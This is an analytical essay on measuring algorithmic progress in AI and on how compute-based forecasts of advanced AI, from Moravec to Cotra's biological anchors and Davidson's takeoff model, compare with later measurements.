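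*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found rates of algorithmic progress "higher, but broadly consistent with prior work". Its definition of progress is also broader, because the 2024 study covered only initial training, while test scores also reflect post-training and the time a model spends reasoning. If the formula includes only training compute, it counts gains from using more compute to answer questions as algorithmic progress.

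A rough calculation shows why such estimates have wide ranges. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on this scale. Suppose training compute grew fivefold a year and each tenfold increase in compute adds k units. Algorithms must then account for the remaining growth:

log₁₀(yearly gain from algorithms) = 0.55 / k − log₁₀5.

If k, the assumed value of compute, is 0.6, algorithms improved 1.7-fold a year. If k is 0.4, they improved 4.7-fold, and if it is 0.3, almost 14-fold. Halving k from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the estimated rate of algorithmic progress about eightfold.

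*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate with total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in inputs such as labour and capital don't explain. It argues that multiplying compute by a single factor for algorithms is a mistake, because most past algorithmic gains helped large training runs more than small ones. *GATE* had already listed this as a limitation of effective compute, which represents algorithmic progress as one number that applies equally to runs of every size.

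## Innovations whose benefit grows with scale

A scale-dependent innovation is a new method whose advantage over the old one changes with compute. If much of the algorithmic progress since 2012 came from such innovations, growing compute made old ideas more valuable, and the regressions attributed part of that gain to new ideas.

To find the sources of the estimated 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments.

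### Testing the innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every version reached.

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
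| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler algorithm for adjusting the weights | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of the order of the tokens | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function inside each neuron | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09-fold |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05-fold |

Multiplying the separately measured savings overestimated the combined gain. Including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold, but the full modern transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. For four changes made to transformers after 2017, the prediction was 3.55-fold and the measured gain 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold when the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted lines. They suggested an analogy with putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run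 worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The ablations in the AlexNet paper could exaggerate the gains from individual changes for the same reason.

Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few of a network's many sub-networks for each token, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens:

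7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76.

That leaves a factor of about 290 between the gains they could find at small scale and the 22,000-fold estimate.

### LSTMs and transformers as compute grows

To see whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes. One was the modern transformer, another was a "retro" transformer without the four later changes, and the third was an LSTM. They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted

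loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−b),

where C is training compute. The exponent b was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. On a logarithmic graph the two transformer lines are nearly parallel, while the LSTM's is flatter and falls further behind as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

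The exponents show how quickly this advantage grows. When a transformer uses compute C, the compute an LSTM needs to match it grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, and each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the advantage by

10^0.39 ≈ 2.5.

At 2017 compute levels, the fitted lines give an advantage of about 77-fold. This is close to the 61-fold saving Hernandez and Brown found in translation, but well above the 7.2-fold gain Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. Part of the difference may arise because a regression with one fixed factor would average over runs of very different sizes.

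### The extrapolation to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a training run in 2023. They credited 352-fold to the replacement of LSTMs by transformers whose developers followed Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. The move to Hoffmann's rule added 3.7-fold, and all the innovations with a constant benefit added 2.6-fold. Without rounding, the product is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes supply

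(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 ≈ 88%

of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the researchers thought better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in the exponents might explain the rest.

The 3.7-fold gain from replacing Kaplan's rule is an odd kind of progress, because the rule dates only from 2020 and replacing it corrected a recent mistake. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know which rule many developers had followed. They calculated the factor with Hoffmann's original constants, and the constants as corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues give about 2.4. Using the lower factor would hardly affect the 88%, because the experiments measured transformers with a near-optimal division of compute, and the researchers worked backwards from those to the version that followed Kaplan's rule. They would just attribute more of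 the gain to the transformer and less to the change of rule.

The length of the extrapolation is a much bigger problem. None of the models had more than 29 million parameters. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, the largest run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 1/65,000 of the 2023 budget. Even the 29-fold figure probably required some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the same formula, while the fitted line reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷.

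Over such a distance, a small error in the exponents has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they held the predictions at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed only the exponent, which also changes the predictions for the models they had trained, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first test is more sensible because it stays consistent with the measurements, but its highest estimate is still 74 times its lowest. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the logarithmic gain throughout, so that conclusion is safer than the 3,360-fold estimate.

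The choice of LSTM also matters. Gundlach and colleagues used one layer, because two layers did worse at every size they tried, and left out later variants of the design. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of model, but conceded that a thorough search at every size might have found LSTMs that scaled better. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers, and few have made a similar effort for LSTMs. The training setup traced the LSTM's errors back over only 32 tokens at a time, which may have hurt its performance. But the passages were just 128 tokens long, which may have helped it, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens.

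### Do better designs change the exponent?

The argument depends on whether a new design can make the line steeper, and earlier studies mostly suggested that it can't. Hestness and colleagues found that better methods lowered the whole line without changing its slope. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for machine translation in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*. They trained a standard transformer, a hybrid with an LSTM in its second half, and a GPT-style transformer on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs, and found that a single exponent fitted all three.

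If two designs' error falls with the same exponent as data grows, the worse design can match the better one by using a fixed multiple of the data. Bansal and colleagues found that error was roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the amount of data while data was the limiting factor. A design with 5% more error would then need 1.05⁴, or about 1.22, times as much data to match the better one.

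These results conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues less than they seem to. Bansal and colleagues varied the data but kept the models at about 300 million parameters, and the exponent for compute also depends on how well a design uses extra parameters. Their hybrid still used a transformer to read the original sentence, and they warned that the finding might not hold for very different designs.

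The closest precedent suggests that an innovation's benefit depends on scale. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of recorded speech, using up to 23,000 hours of commands and questions spoken at home. The error above its irreducible minimum fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving it took 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times as much with a transformer. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected transformers to overtake them as models grew.

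The transformer's relative efficiency also grows with compute on speech, but more slowly than on text. By the same calculation as before, it grows about 1.5-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, or roughly 8-fold over five orders of magnitude, compared with about 90-fold for text. The difference may come from the task, but it is another reason not to rely on an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude from one set of small models.

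Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, drew a similar distinction between compute-dependent innovations, whose main benefits come at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They put the transformer in the first group and used the original translation results to estimate its gain at 20- to 50-fold. Those results show a large gain, but they cover too narrow a range of compute to show whether it grew with scale.

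Their own experiments covered two sizes of language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Innovation | Their classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84-fold | 1.42-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87-fold | 1.35-fold |
| Both, with FlashAttention | independent | 3.48-fold | 1.80-fold |
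| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67-fold | 0.93-fold |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52-fold | 0.96-fold |

The table gives Sanderson and colleagues' framework only weak support, though they took it as confirmation. As the model grew, the "dependent" methods only stopped doing harm, and the "independent" ones lost much of their benefit. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both "dependent" methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the researchers' definition should give a gain of at least 1. The researchers also trained every model for 50,000 steps, while the full-size version needs about 600,000 to finish, so some of the differences may reflect how quickly a model learns early in training.

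Data quality could also explain the missing gains, because Gundlach and colleagues used the same web text throughout. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a later open model, with improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025. They warned against a naive reading of their result, which would credit most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 to better data. Both models are transformers, so the comparison begins after the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. The two studies are therefore compatible, and both suggest that later refinements to the transformer mattered less than people had assumed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise says that much measured efficiency may come from data quality and from scaling up a few innovations, and that earlier research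 had mostly overlooked both.

### Counting the method first or the compute first

As with the chess engines, any split of past progress between compute and ideas depends on a convention about which one we count first. Suppose compute rises from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP while a new method replaces an old one. The new method has no advantage at 10¹⁶ FLOP and a hundredfold advantage at 10²⁴. The table gives effective compute, which is the compute the old method would need to get the same result.

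| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| New method | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Effective compute rises by ten orders of magnitude, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶. If we introduce the method first, it has no effect until compute grows, so we credit all ten orders to compute. If we increase compute first, it adds eight orders and the method then adds two, so we credit 20% of the gain to ideas. Averaging the two results, as Shapley values do, gives ideas 10%.

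No experiment could show which answer is right, because all the facts are already in the table. Introducing the method first measures how much it helped a developer with a small budget, while introducing it last measures how much it helped one with a large budget. The average is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't describe either developer.

The same choice affects the estimates for language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the innovations they counted gave a gain of about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold for one of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Effective compute grew by about 9.6 orders of magnitude from an LSTM at the lower level to a modern model at the higher one. Better methods account for 14% of that growth if we count them before the increase in computing power, 37% if we count them after it, and 25% on average.

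The measured speed of algorithmic progress depends just as much on the point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute, with no change in method. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Against an ordinary transformer, their advantage stays at twofold, so the measured rate of progress is zero. A forecaster who saw only the first figure might expect new ideas to keep arriving at a steady pace, even though the method never changed.

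If existing methods gain value as compute grows, compute is more informative to a forecaster than its growth rate alone suggests. But a method's value starts to grow only after someone invents it, and most of the reconstructed gain comes from one invention in 2017. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past importance of such methods as only weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a bad guide to future ones. That seems too mild for forecasts that extend a smooth trend, since a history dominated by one invention provides very little evidence about when the next will come.

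### Ideas that suit the available chips

Compute can also influence which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, who later emphasised the limits of scaling, used the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is deep learning, which became widely accepted only about three decades after most of its components were invented. She blamed the delay largely on CPUs, which pass data through a narrow channel between processor and memory and so handle large matrix multiplications badly. Chip makers had little reason to build anything else, because the next generation of general-purpose chips would soon overtake a specialised one. Several groups built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but by her account many of these suited logic programming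 better than neural networks, and others cost too much to develop without a consumer market. Software added to the delay, because the main AI languages, LISP and Prolog, suited hand-written rules but were awkward for neural networks. Graphics cards, which were built for games, ended the delay by accident.

The history is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Raina and colleagues found that a graphics card trained networks 12 to 72 times faster than a CPU. If CPUs double in speed every 18 months, they make up a factor of 12 in about five years and a factor of 72 in about nine. The wrong kind of chip could therefore explain about five to nine years of the delay. The rest needs another cause, such as slow computers of every kind, small datasets or missing methods. Hooker also noted that a 2013 system used two CPU cores and four graphics cards to do the same task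 for which the Google system of Le and colleagues had used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012.

She acknowledged that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her modern candidate is the capsule network, an image recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on chips designed for matrix multiplication. The example shows that hardware can put an idea at a disadvantage, but not that anything valuable was lost, because nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten convolutional ones with equal support.

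If Hooker is right, forecasts in MIPS or FLOP leave out something important, because they treat all operations as interchangeable. A machine may perform enough operations per second and still be poorly suited to the method that needs them. Sutton thought general methods won in his histories because they made better use of growing computation, but Hooker's argument suggests that some may have won because they suited the chips that manufacturers happened to be improving.

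The transformer suits graphics processors particularly well. An LSTM reads tokens one at a time, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens at once and compares them with each other, making up to a million comparisons per layer. These would be slow on a machine that does one operation at a time, but a graphics processor can do many of them in parallel.

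Sanderson and colleagues gave this parallelism as the reason the transformer's benefit depends on scale. Parallelism can't directly explain the gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because they counted operations, and an operation counts the same whether a chip performs it alone or alongside thousands of others. The transformer's advantage in training time is in addition to its advantage in operations. Parallelism may still have mattered indirectly, by making large transformers practical to train.

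FlashAttention shows that counting operations can miss much of an innovation's benefit. It reorganises the transformer's comparisons so that a graphics processor spends less time moving data between its large, slow memory and its small, fast one. Its value therefore depends entirely on the design of a particular kind of chip. In tests by Sanderson and colleagues, it saved almost no operations but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

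Success on today's chips may also make the transformer harder to replace. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by gradually refining all of it. Algorithms can also influence which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to develop algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them. But Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers prefer methods that already have many users.

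### The compute needed to find new methods

Moravec and Branwen argued that researchers find better methods by trial and error, and so find them faster with more compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much compute researchers need to do this. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in pre-training. For each one, he added up the compute used in every experiment in the paper that introduced it.

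Many of the totals were small. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which would have taken about 16 days if the machine ran at a third of its peak speed. That is about 1/4,000 of the compute DeepMind used to train AlphaGo Zero in the same year. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, usually because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, though some required many chips for a short test. About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

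However, the requirements are rising quickly. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute required grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Barnett calculated that if this continued, the typical innovation of this kind would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, about three times what it took to train GPT-3. Part of the growth may reflect how much compute researchers had, since people with larger computers tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need to.

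Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that each innovation built on, and most later tests at larger scale. They are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though careful researchers might have made the same discoveries with less compute than the figures show. He also left out post-training and the unpublished methods of closed laboratories, where the largest experiments probably take place.

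Gundlach and colleagues worried that researchers without much compute would miss a scale-dependent innovation because it might look unimpressive in a small test. The transformer doesn't seem to have had this problem. On their fitted lines, it had a 29-fold advantage over the LSTM after about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a tenth of AlexNet's training compute. The published experiments that introduced the transformer used about 85 times as much compute as AlexNet. Four machines like the one that trained AlexNet could have run those experiments in about four months, if they had run transformers as efficiently as AlexNet.

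A shortage of compute is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the transformer appeared in 2017 and not in 2012. Barnett's figure omits failed experiments, which may have used many times more compute, but a large company could have supplied even ten times his figure in 2012, the year Google used 16,000 processor cores on a single network. Researchers did, however, have less reason to look for highly parallel designs before graphics processors became standard.

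## How the compute-based forecasts have fared

Forecasters who relied on hardware trends gave specific figures years in advance, so readers can compare each part of a forecast with what happened. Moravec's forecasts have been tested the longest. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra adapted his approach to systems that need training, and researchers have since measured most of the growth rates she projected.

### Moravec's hardware

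Moravec's 1976 forecast failed because hardware didn't improve as fast as he expected. He predicted that by about 1986, $1 million would buy the power of a human brain, which he then put at about 1 million MIPS. A Sun-3 workstation of 1986 ran at 2 MIPS and cost about $10,000, so $1 million bought around 200 MIPS, one five-thousandth of the target. Because the predicted hardware didn't arrive, the failure is no evidence of what such hardware would have achieved.

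In 1998 he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, at a cost of about $1,000. Checking this takes a conversion, because manufacturers now rate the chips used for AI in FLOP/s. MIPS counts instructions of every kind, while FLOP/s counts only arithmetic, and a chip can be much better at one than the other. If one instruction equals one operation, the target is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* uses a formula based on the ratings of real computers instead, with both speeds in millions per second:

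MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89.

For 100 million MIPS this gives about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than a third of the first figure.

Grace (2015) checked the prices halfway through the forecast period. Moravec's curve, extended to 2015, implied that a billion operations per second should cost about $1, but she estimated the actual price at $3. At that price, a $1,000 machine was 90 to 300 times too slow, depending on the conversion. If performance per dollar then doubled every 21 months, Epoch AI's recent rate for AI chips, a $1,000 machine would reach the lower target in about 2026 and the higher one near the end of 2029.

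Graphics cards got there sooner. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, released in early 2025 at $999, has a peak speed of about 56 trillion operations per second, above the lower target and more than half the higher one. The price doesn't include the rest of the computer, and programs rarely reach peak speed, but the forecast looks good by this measure.

Moravec's forecast looks worse for general-purpose processors. The Foresight Institute quotes a later passage in which he matched the personal computers of 2008 to a brain weighing 0.1 grams. On his scale, where a 1,500-gram brain equals 100 million MIPS, that is about 7,000 MIPS. The 1997 Gateway in his table offered 119 MIPS per $1,000. If a typical 2008 machine cost $1,000, speed per dollar had doubled about every 23 months, and at that rate home computers would reach 100 million MIPS around 2034. So the forecast probably holds only if graphics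 processors count, and Moravec had expected the advantage of these specialised chips to be short-lived.

The $1,000 budget is also a strange threshold. Moravec chose it because human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, but a person's work costs far more than $1,000. Grace compared hourly costs. At $3 per billion operations per second, hardware for 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would have cost $90,000 in 2015, or about $3.40 an hour over three years of continuous use. She calculated that in about 2009 such hardware became cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour. If Moravec's estimate, the conversion and the prices were all correct, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

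Intelligent machines did not arrive with the hardware, which is a more serious problem for Moravec than a few years' error in the price of home computers. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't solve this problem. Coefficient Giving's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about 30 times higher, but at the rate prices were falling in Grace's calculation, it moves the date when the hardware became cheap enough only from 2009 to about 2015.

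### The abilities and the date

The 1998 paper also estimated the computing power needed for particular abilities, and one estimate was surprisingly accurate. Moravec estimated that a program would need about 10,000 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in clutter. AlexNet, which recognised objects in ordinary photographs, would need about 13,000 MIPS to process ten images per second, counting one operation as one instruction. The tasks differ, so the match may be partly luck. The same approach failed badly for chess, where Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS turned out to be about 40,000 times more than necessary.

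Moravec's dates took no account of training. A 10,000-MIPS machine could nearly have run the finished AlexNet at that speed, but it would have needed about a year and a half to train the network. The omission may explain why hardware that could supposedly run a mind became affordable years before anyone could produce one.

He also predicted the order in which machines would master human abilities. He pictured human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands and was already under water, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. Robots' hands have been slow to improve, as he predicted. But he also expected conversation on any subject to come last, and language models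 became good at it while robots still struggled with ordinary housework.

Of his dates for human-level AI, 2020 was too early and 2050 is still open.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Her report asked when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, one that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. In her model this becomes possible in the first year when

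spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms ≥ training requirement.

The requirement is the compute that training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew that amount, so Cotra estimated it using several comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. The main ones assumed a model about as computationally powerful as a human brain. They differed in the time horizon, which is roughly how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. For the same compute, a system that gets feedback every second can learn from many more examples than one that gets feedback only after finishing a week-long project. The requirement rises in proportion to the horizon, so going from one second to one day multiplies it by 86,400.

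Another anchor was the total computation done by the brains of all the animals in our evolutionary history. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a February 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives this as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into a probability distribution, which left some chance that no amount of compute would be enough. An earlier Astral Codex Ten post puts the median requirement at 10³⁵ FLOP.

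GPT-3 had used a little over 10²³ FLOP, so developers had about 12 orders of magnitude to cover. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Reaching 10³⁵ by 2053 takes average growth of

10^(12/33) ≈ 2.3-fold a year.

Cotra's model started with faster growth than this, about 3.6-fold a year by Alexander's account. If that rate had continued, the date would have been about 2042. The median is roughly a decade later mostly because Cotra expected growth to slow once spending on a single system approached what an economy could afford.

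### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model in 2023. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In Cotra's model, only people and money produce progress, whereas in Davidson's, AI systems gradually take over research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the arrival of the next systems.

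The size of that effect depends on what he called the effective FLOP gap, the difference in effective compute between a system that can do 20% of tasks and one that can do them all. His central estimate was about four orders of magnitude. A wide gap gives partly automated research years to speed up progress before AGI arrives, whereas with a narrow gap most of the acceleration comes afterward. According to Alexander, the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

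According to Open Philanthropy's page for the report, the main assumption is that AGI comes from improving and scaling up current approaches rather than from a new paradigm. Davidson's model therefore addresses McCarthy's objection about missing ideas only by assuming that researchers already have the big ones.

### The report card

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements, and most of his corrections also apply to Cotra. Alexander's retrospective gives the following yearly growth rates. The expected figure for physical compute comes from dividing one of the other two by the other.

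| Quantity | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Effective compute grew about three times as fast each year as expected. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 77% of that error.

The rest of the error came from longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson left out. Epoch AI found that since 2020, developers have lengthened their largest training runs by about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing the measured 3.6-fold annual growth by 1.4 leaves 2.6-fold growth from spending and cheaper chips, slightly less than the 2.8 in the forecast. Cotra's 2020 forecast, which was in Moravec's tradition, therefore predicted the boom in data-centre spending quite well. It was nearly right about hardware, and its errors were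 mainly about ideas.

Algorithms' share of the error depends on which figures one uses. Crox's own post gives growth of about 12-fold, against an expected 2.5-fold, and Epoch AI now estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year rather than 3.6-fold. With either correction, algorithms account for only 50 to 60% of the error, and compute was a larger surprise than Alexander suggests.

Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part of the model she had spent least time on. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found a gain of 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate of 1.3-fold, which halves the compute needed about every 2.6 years, because researchers could tune their methods directly to a narrow test like ImageNet but not to a transformative system that didn't exist yet. Without this adjustment, her estimate would still have been well below 3.0-fold a year,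 so relying on a study with such an easy target contributed more to the error than the adjustment did.

The threefold rate is uncertain, though. It is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to 2023, but Cotra needed the rate after 2020, and GPT-3, released that year, was already a transformer. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that replacing LSTMs with transformers produced most of the measured gain, much of that gain came before the period she was forecasting. On the other hand, the threefold rate leaves out reasoning models, which arrived in 2024. Cotra's rate was probably too low, but nobody has measured by how much.

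### The objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the whole method. According to Alexander, he thought the anchors had little to do with how anyone would build AI, and he expected a new paradigm that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 could not have built a working aeroplane by using a bigger engine budget more efficiently. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so AI could arrive before Cotra's date even without a new paradigm.

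The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, any requirement is eventually met, even one as large as evolution's. His second, brief objection turned out to be the important one. He said readers should be wary of the forecast for algorithms because it rested on one paper about image classifiers.

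Similarly, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued that the forecast was too confident because Cotra gave the requirement a wide probability distribution but used single values for the rates of progress. The rough calculation in the table supports him. It keeps the requirement and the expected growth in physical compute fixed, assumes that growth never slows, and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress.

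| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | 17.8 | 2038 |
| 3.0-fold (Epoch AI) | 13.1 | 2033 |

All three rates had some support, and the choice among them moves the date by almost nine years. Alexander notes that Cotra's distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Putting a distribution over the rates as well would have given those dates more weight.

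Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that they hardly mattered. The very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the middle one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the median. He also thinks the choice of horizon makes little difference over 12 orders of magnitude, but at 3.6-fold growth a year, moving from a one-second to a one-day horizon adds about nine years, as much as the error about algorithms.

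A critic replied to his post that the forecast couldn't be defended by saying its errors cancel out. If an economist's growth forecast included one scenario in which Christ returns and another in which aliens share their technology, the two might balance, but a finance minister would still doubt the rest of the forecast. Averaging works when several methods measure the same thing with random errors, or when the process that suggests the possibilities is sound, and the critic took the nematodes as proof that this process was unsound. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't explain the late date, because removing the odd anchors would have left the median about where it was.

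In the same reply, the critic disputed Alexander's view that no paradigm shift had occurred. Alexander treats reasoning models as a kink in the trend, too small to show on a scale of many orders of magnitude. The critic thought they were exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, since they let developers improve a model without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Scores on Epoch AI's index have risen much faster with reasoning models, which supports the critic on the size of the change. But reasoning models are still transformers trained on text and then trained further, so calling them a new paradigm overstates the difference. Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra did, though he gets less credit than if he had named a date.

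### Correction or refit

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers, and he finds this encouraging for forecasting in general. If a model's structure is sound but its inputs are wrong, measuring the inputs properly should improve its forecasts. But only one of the two things Crox changed was a measured growth rate.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
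|---|---|
| Original settings of the interactive version | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The average date across Crox's scenarios was 2030. His first change was to put Epoch AI's measured growth rates for compute and algorithms into the model, which brought the date forward by five or six years. This is a genuine correction, because Epoch AI measured those rates without reference to any date for AGI.

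His second change, which is closer to a refit, lowered Davidson's requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022 to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the work of AI research and estimated their effective compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. He then used Davidson's guess about the size of the remaining gap to estimate the compute needed for 100%. He conceded that the 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence. This step also replaces the biological estimate with an impression of how capable current systems are, so the new date depends little on comparisons with the brain.

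The corrected date hasn't passed a test either. It matches what many forecasters now expect, but their expectations and the new inputs both reflect the rapid progress since 2020. If someone had chosen these inputs in 2020 and AGI then arrived in 2030, that would be a success. So far, the model has only been shown to produce a widely expected date from recent data. It has had a narrower success, because Cotra's advance projections of spending and chip prices were close.

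### Forecasting in late 2026

Forecasters still use effective compute, but they rely less on comparisons with the brain to decide how much is needed. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures, bases the requirement on METR's measurements of task length. The group estimates how long a task an AI system must handle before it can automate programming, and how much more effective compute that would take. Kokotajlo (2026) described a tentative plan to revise the group's dates every quarter as evidence comes in, which should make its forecasts easier to assess than Moravec's.

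According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months. If task length keeps doubling every four months from the late-2025 record of 4 hours 49 minutes, systems will reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in mid-2027 and three months in early 2028. If it doubles every eight months, the dates would be 2029 and 2030. The pace of the trend therefore affects the forecast more than the exact threshold does. Moravec had the opposite problem, since his trend was steady but his target was unclear. The weak point of these projections is that a month on METR's scale may not correspond to a month of real work.

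Revenue is a different kind of evidence from test scores, because customers pay for work that is useful to them. In Crox's central scenario, leading developers' revenue grew threefold to tenfold during 2025. Revenue also limits how long compute can keep growing. If a developer spends a tenth of its revenue on its largest training run, and each year the cost of that run rises 3.5-fold while revenue doubles, the run would take all of the revenue after about four years.

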